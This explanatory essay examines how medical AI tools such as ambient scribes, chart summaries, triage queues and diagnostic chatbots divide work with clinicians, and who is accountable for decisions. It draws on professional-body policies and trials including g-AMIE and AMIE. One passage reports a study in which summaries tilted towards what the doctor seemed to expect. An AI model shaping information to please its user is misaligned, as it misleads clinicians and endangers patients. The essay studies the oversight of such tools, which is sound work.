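# AI Organises, Clinicians Decide: The Division of Labour in Medicine and Who Answers for the Result

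## The argument for letting AI organise and clinicians decide

Artificial intelligence (AI) is used in everyday medical care mostly to gather patients' records, write up consultations and summarise long files. Some systems also suggest a diagnosis or treatment, and a few can act without waiting for approval. Hospitals, regulators and professional bodies therefore have to decide which tasks software may carry out and which must stay with a clinician (a doctor, nurse or other licensed professional). The large American physicians' organisations favour a division of labour in which AI gathers, sorts and summarises information while a clinician makes every decision and answers for the result. Supporters expect this to save clinicians time and make clear who is accountable.

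An ordinary visit to a family doctor shows roughly how AI and clinicians divide the work. A woman of 64 with diabetes and high blood pressure has felt dizzy for two weeks. Before she arrives, software condenses several years of her records into a half-page *chart summary* of her medicines, her latest blood tests and the main points of a letter from a heart clinic. While she and the doctor talk, software called an *ambient scribe* listens and drafts the clinical note. The doctor asks when the dizziness comes on, measures her blood pressure while she is lying down and again when she stands, and sees it drop. The doctor concludes that her blood-pressure tablets are too strong, halves the dose, orders a blood test and signs the note.

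*Organising* means collecting, transcribing, sorting, ranking and summarising the information about her before a decision. *Deciding* means settling on the diagnosis, the test and the new dose, and authorising them. The division is not always this neat. Questioning her and taking her blood pressure are also ways of collecting information, so the clinician still does some of the organising. If the software had also listed likely causes of dizziness beside the summary, with the likeliest at the top, it would have been acting as *clinical decision support*, the general name for software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations. Making such a list involves ranking, as organising does, but the items ranked are possible answers to the question the doctor has to decide.

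### Dividing tasks between people and machines

The idea of giving each task to the person or machine that does it better is much older than medical AI. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control in which he and nine co-authors compared people with the machines of the day in eleven short statements. Engineers still call it the Fitts list. According to the list, people are better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, reasoning inductively (from cases to a general conclusion), exercising judgement, and storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant fact at the right time. Machines are faster and more powerful, and are better at routine work, storing information briefly, deduction, calculation and doing many things at once.

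Fitts's list assigns judgement to the human, as the medical bodies would wish. But it also assigns the human the task of finding the relevant fact in a very large store, which is what a chart summary is for. Fitts and his colleagues wrote only of "present-day machines" and added that nobody could foresee what later ones would do. On the logic of the list, people keep judgement only for as long as they are better at it. Anyone who defends the clinician's role on grounds of performance therefore has to accept that a better machine would end it, whereas a defence on grounds of accountability does not depend on who performs better.

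Critics have attacked the list for decades, and Fitts himself called it "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962. The most relevant objection comes from the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods. They argue that a computer cannot take over a human weakness and leave everything else unchanged, because each transfer creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unplanned ones. De Winter and Dodou (2011) defend the list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They reply that it captures the main regularity of automation, which is that people automate what machines do better, and that its rivals give a designer no explicit answer about whether to automate a given task.

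De Winter and Dodou also point to passages in the 1951 report that its critics tend to overlook. Fitts and his colleagues urged great caution in assuming that a person can monitor a complex automatic machine and take over when it breaks down. They expected pilots who relied on the autopilot to lose some of their skill in manual flying. They also sketched four possible arrangements for air traffic control, ranging from full automation to one in which human operators keep primary control and machines help by analysing, transmitting and displaying data. The last is very close to what medical bodies now propose.

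A finer instrument came from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, so the choice is no longer between a human task and a machine task. The dizzy patient's visit divides up like this:

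| Stage | In the consultation | Who does it under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Pulling results and letters from the record, recording the conversation, examining the patient | Mostly software, though the doctor still asks and examines |
| Information analysis | Condensing the record, showing the trend in her blood pressure | Software, alongside the doctor's own reading |
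| Decision selection | Settling on the cause, choosing the lower dose | The doctor |
| Action | Issuing the prescription, ordering the test | The doctor authorises and software transmits |

So the proposal would automate much of the first two stages and little of the last two. Where software reaches the third stage, for instance by suggesting a diagnosis, the medical bodies want a *human in the loop*, a person who must review or approve the output before it takes effect. Like the critics of the Fitts list, Parasuraman and colleagues worried that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. A doctor who works from a summary therefore has the new task of reading it well and knowing when to distrust it.

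### The five premises

Supporters rarely set the case out as a formal argument. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. Organising can be separated from deciding. Software can prepare the information without settling what the clinician will conclude from it.
2. AI organises well and cheaply.
3. This frees clinicians' time, which they can spend on patients or on harder decisions.
4. Clinicians can check what the AI gives them and depart from it.
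5. Therefore the decision is theirs, and they can answer for it.

The fifth is the conclusion, and it depends on the first and the fourth. If the summary has already steered the doctor towards one diagnosis, the decision is less the doctor's own than the signature suggests. And if doctors seldom notice errors in a summary, their approval is weak evidence that anyone checked it.

Much of the second premise's appeal comes from the volume of data. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care*, a position paper of the American College of Physicians (ACP), Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues (2024) observe that health apps now collect more information about people than even the most astute physician could sift through, let alone apply. This shows that physicians need help, but not that AI can provide it, and the same paper warns that relying on AI output without a basic understanding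 of the technology can be fatal for patients.

The third premise supplies the practical reason for adopting the arrangement, but it is in tension with the fourth because checking takes time. A doctor who rereads the full record to verify the summary has saved no time, but if the doctor never opens the record, the summary goes unchecked. The argument therefore requires clinicians to check much faster than they could do the work from scratch and still find the errors that matter. Whether they can do this is an empirical question, and most of the case probably depends on the answer.

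Even if all five premises hold, and clinicians check carefully and decide independently, patients might still fare better if the AI decided alone. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* describes an opinion piece in the medical journal *JAMA* that makes roughly this case. The following sections test the premises in turn and then discuss this objection.

The phrase "answer for it" in the fifth premise covers four different things.

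- *Accountability* is being the one who must explain a decision and bear its consequences.
- *Moral responsibility* is deserving praise or blame for the decision, which depends on what the person knew and could control.
- *Professional duty* is the standard of conduct that a profession sets for its members and that licensing boards enforce.
- *Liability* is the legal duty to compensate for harm.

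The duty to explain, the blame and the legal liability often fall on the same person, but they need not. Suppose an AI chart summary left out a heart clinic's warning never to lower a drug's dose, with no sign that anything was missing, and the doctor lowered it. The doctor would still owe the patient an explanation. People could disagree about how much blame the doctor deserved, and a court might look to the hospital or the software's maker for some of the compensation. The federation of the state boards that license American doctors already separates some of these questions. Its guidance on AI lists human accountability as one concern and "responsibility and liability" as another (FSMB, 2024).

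### Who holds the view, and in what words

The American Medical Association (AMA), which convenes more than 190 state and specialty medical societies, uses "AI" to mean "augmented intelligence". The AMA's *Augmented intelligence in medicine* defines this as a conception of AI that stresses its assistive role, with a design that "enhances human intelligence rather than replaces it". The usage dates from the association's first AI policy in 2018. Jesse Ehrenfeld, then a member of its board, said at the time that AI combined with "an irreplaceable human clinician" could deliver care that "outperforms what either can do alone". His claim is much bolder than the definition, which sets out how the AMA wants people to use AI, and only trials can show whether it is true.

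In June 2026 the AMA's policy-making body, the House of Delegates, adopted policies under which AI should serve as "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker". The policies cover clinical decision support and health insurers' decisions, where the association opposes replacing physician review with AI. The delegates asked that clinical tools be transparent enough for physicians to judge a recommendation, and that some tools show the grade of the evidence behind it. They also recommended training before anyone uses AI to write in the medical record, since a generated note may contain errors that interfere with care.

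The June policies do not rule out autonomous systems, though. Henry (2026) reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that the delegates told the AMA to seek laws under which autonomous or semi-autonomous tools, including those that diagnose or prescribe, work within a physician-led team and "at the direction of the treating physician". This is a looser arrangement than one in which a clinician makes every decision, because a doctor who directs a prescribing system may not choose each prescription.

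Two months later the association and the non-profit Digital Medicine Society published a joint statement, AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026). It names five lasting responsibilities of physicians: preserving trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgement, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the responsible use of technology, and advancing the profession. The responsibility to exercise clinical judgement comes closest to the five-premise argument. AI may generate information and identify patterns, while physicians weigh competing risks and make decisions that fit the patient's circumstances and goals. The two organisations reason that the physician's judgement matters more as technology takes over more of the information processing.

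In its statement, the AMA says patients will rely on physicians for the "synthesis, discernment, and accountability that technology alone cannot" provide. This complicates a clean division between organising and deciding, because summarising a chart is also synthesis. Either the AMA means something more than condensing a record, such as fitting the facts to the patient's life, or it has assigned physicians a task they are already handing over to AI.

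The ACP, whose 163,000 members are mostly specialists in internal medicine, takes the same side. In the 2024 paper, Daneshvar and colleagues wrote that AI should "complement and not supplant" the reasoning and decisions of clinicians. They wanted AI tools to lighten clinicians' workload at every stage of development and use, and they held developers accountable for how their models perform, so responsibility would not fall on clinicians alone. The college published a paper on ethics on 31 August (ACP, 2026). According to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026), it argues there that AI cannot be accountable to patients, appreciate a patient's values over time or form a therapeutic bond. This defence differs from Ehrenfeld's because it rests on what a patient is owed, so it would hold even if AI diagnosed more accurately than clinicians.

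The AMA's position is also still changing. Its October 2026 framework on AI that performs clinical functions holds that authority "should be earned through evidence", according to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that in November the association's delegates backed legal protection for doctors who decline an AI recommendation. The AMA also maintains the billing codes American clinicians use, which already sort AI services into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition* describes a proposal to let hospitals bill for analyses that algorithms produce with no physician involved at the point of care.

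### What physicians use AI for

Two accounts of the same survey give different figures for the share of physicians who use AI in their practices. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), gives 81%, while the trade outlet TechTarget gives 72% in *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* (2026).

Both figures come from the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which 1,692 physicians completed in full or in part in January and February. Of the 1,342 who answered the question about use, 72% picked at least one AI application that they had brought into their practice. Another 9% were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The AMA labelled the sum of the two "any awareness or use", but the press release reported it simply as use, for which the correct figure is 72%.

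The slip also inflates the reported growth. The press release says use more than doubled, from 38% in 2023 to 81%, but the 2023 questionnaire had no "unsure" option. Like for like, use rose from 38% to 72%, slightly less than double. Even that comparison is loose, because the list of applications grew from 15 to 17 and the AMA did not check physicians' self-reported answers against what their organisations had installed.

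The applications themselves say more about the division of labour:

| Application | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
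| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

The most common use is summarising research, which does not organise information about a particular patient. Chart summaries do, and their share more than doubled in two years. Of the physicians who answered, 73% expect automation to cut their administrative work, which is the third premise stated as a forecast. They are less sure of the fifth premise. Asked to rank seven regulatory measures by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their readiness to adopt it, 31% put clear liability rules first, more than chose any other measure.

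Current use also goes beyond organising. A care plan contains decisions about treatment, so a physician who asks AI to draft one also receives proposed decisions. Assistive diagnosis falls entirely within the third stage of Parasuraman and colleagues' model. Among physicians who considered it relevant to their practice, 45% used it or expected to by the end of 2026.

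## How the work is divided in real systems

The AI tools that physicians use differ in how much the software does before a clinician steps in. An AI scribe writes up a conversation the doctor has just had, while some chatbots question the patient on their own and draft a diagnosis. Tools that summarise charts or sort a queue of work fall between these two. In each case a clinician has to act before the output can affect the patient, but that step ranges from signing a document to just reading the output carefully.

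### Ambient scribes

An ambient scribe processes audio from the consultation, and some products also draw on the patient's record. According to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, the usual outputs are a transcript, a summary note, letters to the patient or another doctor, and the accompanying standard clinical codes. NHS England tells hospitals and practices to ensure that users review and approve any output before further action.

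American practice is similar. *Initial Best Practices for Ambient Listening Technology for Clinical Documentation* (2025), from the informatics association AMIA, recommends that clinicians accept or edit each draft before moving on to the next patient, and that no text enters the note until they do. It also favours links from the summary back to the transcript, though not every vendor offers them. Cleveland Clinic's *Less typing more talking* describes the same approval rule in a large hospital system. Use was voluntary, and more than 4,000 of the 6,000 eligible clinicians were using the AI scribe within 15 weeks.

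The scribe is the easiest of these tools to check, because the doctor was in the room. NHS England warns that a scribe may record a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis. A doctor who reads the draft straight after the visit has a fair chance of noticing such an error.

Some AI scribes also go beyond taking notes and suggest referrals or other actions. A clinician who types free-text instructions may get output that the maker never intended, such as a proposed diagnosis. NHS England wants suppliers to build in limits to prevent this, especially in products that are not registered as medical devices.

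### Chart summaries

A doctor reading a chart summary usually can't check it against memory, because other people wrote most of the record over several years. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, which Stanford Medicine built into its own electronic records. The user chooses a time range and kinds of data, such as notes, laboratory results, medication orders or records from other hospitals. The system passes the selected data to a large language model (the kind of AI behind ordinary chatbots), and the user types a question. Most answers arrive in under 20 seconds.

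Stanford opened ChatEHR to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians in September 2025. In roughly three months, 1,075 people took the training, became regular users and ran 23,000 sessions. About 30% of their queries were for a summary, and another 28% were for something specific from the record, such as whether the patient had recently had chemotherapy.

In one case, pathologists could not diagnose a lymph node biopsy even after almost 70 laboratory stains. ChatEHR found that another institution had recorded a diagnosis of a rare form of squamous cell carcinoma. The pathologists then consulted specialists in skin pathology and reached a definite answer. Organising is most useful in cases like this, where the information already exists but nobody has found it.

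The training video tells users to verify the model's output before basing a decision on it, but this is only an instruction. A scribe's note must be signed before it enters the record, whereas a summary begins to influence the doctor as soon as the doctor reads it, and ChatEHR has no approval step before that point.

AI-written summaries usually contain errors. Shah and colleagues split 719 summaries into single statements and checked each against the patient's record. They estimated an average of 0.73 hallucinations per summary (statements with no support in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradict it). Half of the summaries had no more than one error of either kind. In an earlier pilot, the typical mistakes were in the order of events, numbers such as laboratory values, and who had done what. Some summaries got the whole direction of care wrong, for example by describing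 an investigation of the lungs as one of the heart.

These figures exclude omissions because the method starts from what the summary states. *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* (MacKenzie) reports feedback on 100 drafts from another Stanford tool, which put omissions at 25%, inaccuracies at 20% and hallucinations at 2%. Each morning, that tool emailed drafts to 11 hospital physicians, who could edit or ignore them.

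Some designers try to make checking quicker. Penn Medicine's *Chart Hero*, which was still in testing in January 2026, links each answer to its source document. A doctor can then check a doubtful statement in seconds, although the links are little help with facts missing from the summary.

### Sorted work queues

Scribes and summaries deal with one patient at a time, while queue-sorting software uses scans or records from many patients to rank them by priority or list people to consider. Radiology is the main example. Many departments read images in the order they arrive. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* points out that this practice ignores urgency. Triage software analyses each new image and alerts a radiologist to those that may be urgent. The radiologist then reads the image and writes the report as before.

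American regulation strictly limits what triage software may do. Under the federal rule that FindLaw reproduces, a triage device notifies clinicians about urgent images, but it does not point to any location in the image or remove a case from the queue. Ordinary care remains the default for every patient. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, also defines the device class to exclude any information from the image analysis beyond triage and notification. The radiologist therefore learns that a scan may be urgent but has to work out why without the software's help.

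Moving one patient up a radiology reading list moves others down. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a review of 38 studies in which software that actively reordered the list cut turnaround time by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for software that only sent notifications. Reordering is also riskier when the software misses a serious finding, because it can push that scan towards the back of the list. The article treats this as an unsolved problem.

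Stanford applies similar sorting outside radiology. Its ChatEHR system answers questions and also runs seven fixed routines, several of which search the records for patients who might need a particular service. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice flags on which they gave feedback. Only 20% of the patients they confirmed went on to an inpatient hospice referral, so the flag did not determine who was referred.

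Another routine looks for patients who could move to a less intensive site. Shah and colleagues report that it spares staff from reviewing about 120 charts by hand each day. Somebody eventually reads every scan in the radiology queue, but if nobody opens those 120 charts any more, a suitable patient whom the software misses may never be considered, and the sorting has then in effect made the decision.

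### An AI that interviews the patient

In the most ambitious form of the division, software interviews the patient. The telehealth company K Health uses a chatbot to take the first history and propose diagnoses and treatments. A clinician then reviews the transcript and deals with the patient. General practitioners supervise Mo, a chatbot from the French company Alan, much more closely. A doctor must rate each of its replies within 15 minutes and can edit them or take over.

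Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe both systems and object that clinicians' availability limits how fast live supervision can work. Instead, they propose *asynchronous oversight*, in which the physician reviews the case after the AI has finished talking with the patient. They built it around AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), Google's experimental chatbot for medical conversations, and called the new version g-AMIE, for "guardrailed".

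The guardrail is a ban on individualised medical advice. Vedadi and colleagues define such advice as a diagnosis for the particular patient or a recommendation about what that patient should do, including tests, medicines, referrals and lifestyle changes. Under this ban, g-AMIE interviews the patient by text chat in three phases.

1. *Intake.* It asks about the main complaint, the course of the illness, other symptoms and the patient's history. It keeps a running summary, and moves on when it has enough for a first list of possible diagnoses or reaches a limit on the number of turns.
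2. *Validation.* It asks narrower questions, chosen to tell the candidate diagnoses apart, and updates the list after each answer. The patient does not see the list.
3. *Conclusion.* It summarises what it has heard, asks the patient to confirm or correct it, invites questions, and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.

Patients want to know what is wrong with them, and a chatbot trained to be helpful may tell them. A second AI program, the guardrail agent, therefore checks every reply before it is sent. If it detects individual advice, it rewrites the reply, making up to three attempts per turn. In one test conversation, the patient asked whether the problem could be cancer. g-AMIE acknowledged the worry and replied that it could not give a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities.

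After the interview, a third program writes a SOAP note, a standard format that doctors have used for decades. The name comes from its four parts:

- *Subjective*: what the patient reports, such as symptoms, history and current medicines.
- *Objective*: what someone has measured or observed, such as blood pressure or test results.
- *Assessment*: the likeliest diagnosis and the alternatives, with reasons.
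- *Plan*: the proposed tests, treatments, referrals and follow-up.

The program also drafts a message that explains the diagnosis and next steps to the patient.

The transcript, note and message then appear side by side on a review screen, the "clinician cockpit", which the team designed with ten outpatient physicians. The overseeing physician can edit the note and the message, and must then either send the message or arrange a follow-up consultation with the patient. The patient receives no diagnosis or plan until the physician has chosen.

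Vedadi and colleagues describe g-AMIE's role as strictly intake, but by their own account only the first two parts of its note are summaries. The last two, Assessment and Plan, require clinical reasoning and correspond to the stage that Parasuraman and colleagues called decision selection. So g-AMIE makes the first attempt at the decision and leaves only the authorising wholly to the physician. Vedadi and colleagues place the arrangement at level I of autonomy in the AMA's classification of AI services.

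### What the g-AMIE trial found

The team tested g-AMIE in 60 simulated cases. Half involved conditions that British guidance expects physician assistants to handle, and the other half did not. Actors played each patient in three text chats, one with g-AMIE, one with an early-career primary care physician, and one with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, who in many places work under a physician's supervision. The 20 physicians and 20 other clinicians had to follow the same ban on advice and write the same kind of note and message.

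Another 20 primary care physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, served as overseers. They did not know whether a person or an AI had conducted the interview. Independent physicians, 19 in all, rated the results, but the rows below on diagnosis and next steps come from an automated AI grader, which compared the notes with answers fixed in advance.

| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
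|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews free of individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Warning-sign symptoms covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Correct next steps included in the plan | 38.5% | 34.1% | 32.9% |
| Message accepted by the overseer, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall result after oversight rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

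g-AMIE's advantage was large in diagnosis and small in planning what to do next. The figures for individual advice are softer than they look. A single evaluator rated each conversation, and when three people labelled 1,309 turns from older AMIE dialogues, they agreed on only 80% of them. None of g-AMIE's lapses was a definite case of advice. One was a suggestion that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood-pressure readings.

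The system also got facts wrong, at about the same rate as the people did (12.5% for g-AMIE, 14.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 21% for the physicians). In one note it left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and gave reasons why an inflamed gallbladder was unlikely. An overseer who read only the note would have missed the most important fact for judging that conclusion, but could have checked the transcript on the same screen.

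Overseers spent slightly longer reviewing g-AMIE's cases than those handled by humans, probably because its notes were wordier. The review still took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full consultation by text. This comparison is weak evidence of how much time the arrangement would save over an ordinary visit, because the consultation time comes from an earlier AMIE study and few doctors normally consult by typing.

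The most awkward result for the original proposal is that the overseers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 6.7% of cases and made them worse in 21.7%. With the human clinicians' notes, edits improved the diagnosis in 16.7% to 20% of cases. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that this may partly be regression towards the mean, since a strong draft has more room to get worse than to get better. They also point out that nobody had trained the overseers for the task. The overseers did consistently correct invented details, and their edits improved the recommendations for follow-up. But their review, which is supposed to make the arrangement safe, added little to diagnosis in this trial. A defender of the review step would have to justify it by the rare serious errors it prevents or by accountability.

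Vedadi and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking of doctors and machines, and write, with good reason, that the study probably understates what clinicians can do. Medical students learn to form a diagnosis while they take the history, and physicians are used to telling patients what they think, so the ban went against their habits. One physician in the trial told a patient that blood tests were on the way before any overseer had agreed. The participants had no training in text consultations under these limits, whereas language models are well suited to following written instructions. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also funded the work.

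g-AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has since replaced with newer models. A current model would probably score higher on diagnosis. The findings about how physicians review and edit AI drafts depend less on the model, and could matter more as the drafts improve.

### AMIE with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a different version of AMIE with real patients, who are harder to interview than actors with scripts. It ran at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. Patients with an urgent-care appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. Of the 114 who began, 100 completed the conversation and 98 went on to see their clinician. The study excluded emergencies, pregnant patients, mental-health complaints and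 anyone without a laptop or desktop computer.

Unlike g-AMIE, this version presented possible diagnoses directly to the patient at the end of the chat, with disclaimers, as things to discuss at the appointment. Instead of banning advice, the researchers had a physician watch every conversation live through a shared screen. The physician was to stop the chat if there was a risk of harm to anyone, serious distress or possible clinical harm, or if the patient asked. Afterwards the physician talked to the patient and could correct mistakes.

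No supervisor stopped a conversation. Supervisors added to a conversation three times, once to ask a question to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE after it placed a past operation in the future. This is encouraging, but with no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The patients also knew that someone was watching.

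Eight weeks later, three physicians reviewed the charts to determine each patient's final diagnosis. AMIE's list had included that diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases (90%). It was among the first three suggestions in 75% of cases and at the top in 56%. No test had confirmed the diagnosis for 52 patients, so the comparison relied partly on clinicians' judgement.

Blinded evaluators found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses, or in how appropriate and safe their treatment plans were. The clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. The comparison was uneven because the clinicians could examine the patient, read the full record and see AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. AMIE's treatment plans were for research, and neither patients nor clinicians saw them.

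Clinicians were supposed to read AMIE's summary and transcript before each visit, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned (27%), they said they had not had the chance. Staff had to email the documents because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's records. In 75% of the other 44 surveys, clinicians called the preparation helpful, and in 57% they said it had definitely or probably changed what they did at the appointment. In interviews, clinicians described shifting from gathering information to verifying it.

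An unread transcript did limited harm here because the clinician still saw the patient and could ask everything again. Under asynchronous oversight, the physician may never meet the patient, so a physician who didn't read the transcript would have little besides the AI's draft to go on. The Boston arrangement used more physician time than an ordinary visit, though, because one doctor watched the chat and another clinician saw the patient. That makes sense for a first safety study, but few clinics could staff it routinely.

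The first 50 conversations ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Brodeur and colleagues then switched to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because of delays. Google has since released newer versions of both.

### Separate roles instead of shared cases

In all these systems, the clinician works on material the AI has already worked on. Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol think sharing a case in this way often goes wrong. In a July 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*, they proposed *role separation*, which means giving the AI and the radiologist different tasks or different cases.

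Their reason is that AI assistance has had disappointing results. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* records a talk in which Rajpurkar described a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI alone did better than 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, yet on average the radiologists became no more accurate with its help. Rajpurkar blamed *automation neglect*, which means giving a correct automated suggestion too little weight. Radiologists who see the AI's opinion on every scan risk both this and the opposite error, *automation bias*, which means following a suggestion when other available evidence shows it to be wrong.

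RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, from the society that publishes the journal, sets out three models:

- *AI first.* Software does the opening part of the work, such as assembling the patient's background from the record, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
- *Doctor first.* The radiologist reads the images, and software then writes up the report and drafts recommendations for follow-up.
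- *Case allocation.* Software sorts cases by complexity and clarity. AI handles some alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two combine on the rest.

The AI-first model is close to what the medical bodies want, at least when the software only gathers background. The AI does more than that in Rajpurkar's own example, where it reviews chest X-rays overnight at a trauma centre. Carey reports in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* that Rajpurkar and Topol thought software would have to become much better at managing context before departments could use this model widely. The doctor-first model protects the radiologist's judgement because the radiologist forms an opinion before seeing the AI's. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’ between AI* reports that Rajpurkar and Topol expect the boundaries between the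 models to "often blur", and the same department might use different models at night and for teaching.

Rajpurkar and Topol favour case allocation. In one version, AI clears the scans it finds normal and passes only the abnormal ones to a radiologist. In the symposium talk, Rajpurkar proposed a more selective rule, under which AI reads the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure. Either approach could let radiologists concentrate on the scans that need their attention. Rajpurkar and Topol reject complete automation, and they call for careful pilots with openly shared results and a new way of certifying AI for clinical use. Rajpurkar has a commercial interest in the field as a co-founder of a2z Radiology AI.

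Case allocation nevertheless departs from the original proposal, because when AI clears a scan alone, no clinician decides on the finding or authorises it for that patient. American triage software has to leave every case in the queue, whereas this model saves work by taking cases out. If the AI wrongly clears a scan with an early tumour, no radiologist is in a position to notice. Human judgement is still involved, but earlier, when someone chooses which kinds of scan the AI may clear and how confident it must be. That choice affects thousands of patients whose scans the person making it has not seen.

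## How organising information shapes the decision

A chart summary seems to leave the whole decision to the doctor, unlike software that clears scans on its own. Epic, a large supplier of electronic medical records, sells a summary tool that underwent a trial in 2026. According to the trial record on Tundra Space, the tool "does not provide clinical decision support". This is in effect the argument's first premise, that organising can be separated from deciding.

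In a 2024 *JAMA* article, described in EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization*, the epidemiologist Katherine Goodman and her colleagues argued that a record has many accurate summaries, and that their length, organisation and tone could each influence what a clinician decides. When Goodman gave GPT-4 identical hospital discharge documents with identical instructions, the summaries differed in the conditions they listed and the parts of the history they stressed. In another test, a chest X-ray report mentioned chills and a dry cough, and the summary added "fever", which could lead a doctor towards a diagnosis of pneumonia. The sample was small, so these tests show that such problems can occur but not how often.

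Goodman also found that the summary of a hypothetical patient's earlier admissions changed depending on whether the doctor suspected a heart attack or pneumonia. She treated this as a fault, an example of language models' tendency to give users what they seem to expect. But a doctor who suspects a heart attack needs the cardiac history first, and a good junior colleague would supply it. However, a summary built around one diagnosis may leave out the evidence against it. Fitting the summary to the decision also makes it harder to maintain that organising and deciding are separate.

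### Selection, order, wording and routing

Software that organises a patient's notes can settle part of the outcome through *selection*, by leaving information out. Some of this happens before the AI reads anything. Unless the doctor picks the notes, Epic's tool takes recent ones, up to 24,000 characters or 30 notes. The AI may also omit facts from the notes it reads. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) quotes a physician whose patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant. One of the summarised notes mentioned the assessment, but the summary did not.

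Whether a missing fact counts as an omission depends on who reads the summary. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), which sets out a grading scale for AI summaries, gives the example of a specialist who wants a patient to have a bone-density scan. A summary for the family doctor must mention the scan if that doctor has to order it, but if the specialist has already ordered it, mentioning it is useful rather than essential. The tool that Kahl and colleagues tested used one fixed prompt for both emergency and primary care physicians, even though the two groups look for different things.

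The order of information affects what the doctor sees first. *Dual-stage and Lightweight Patient Chart Summarization for Emergency Physicians* (2025) describes a summary that opens with exactly three facts the physician should know, followed by a paragraph of context. A fact ranked fourth goes into the paragraph, where a hurried reader may miss it.

*Wording* affects how certain or serious a finding sounds. A physician in Kahl and colleagues' study noticed that a summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as moderate when the cardiologist had called it "severe", a difference that can decide whether the patient needs an operation. Outside medicine, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that most of the older models it tested changed the framing of a text, for instance from neutral to negative, in 14.5% to 16% of summaries. *Frame In, Frame Out*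 (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared 27 models and found that AI news summaries often framed events more strongly than human-written ones, with higher rates in science and public health.

*Routing* determines which patients a clinician looks at and how soon. The radiology queues and Stanford's chart searches both do this. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that an AI system often exercises authority before anyone makes a final decision, because it helps define what the decision is about. For example, the system represents need as a predicted cost and risk as a probability. A clinic that ranks patients by predicted cost will call different people first than one that ranks them by how ill they feel, even if the same doctor treats them all.

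### A bleed eight years earlier

An invented case shows how these effects combine. A 78-year-old man has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke by allowing clots to form in the heart. A blood thinner would lower that risk but make bleeding more likely. His doctor's software has put him on a list of patients with atrial fibrillation who take no blood thinner, so when he arrives, he already seems to lack a treatment.

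A patient's record runs to several hundred notes. Eight years ago, while he was taking ibuprofen for his knees, a stomach ulcer bled so badly that he spent two nights in intensive care and needed four units of blood. The summary tool works backwards from the latest note and reaches its limit about three years back, so it leaves out the bleed. It correctly lists his atrial fibrillation, high blood pressure, diabetes and painful knees. The doctor asks whether he has had any bleeding lately, and he truthfully says no. The doctor prescribes a standard dose, and the patient keeps buying ibuprofen at the pharmacy.

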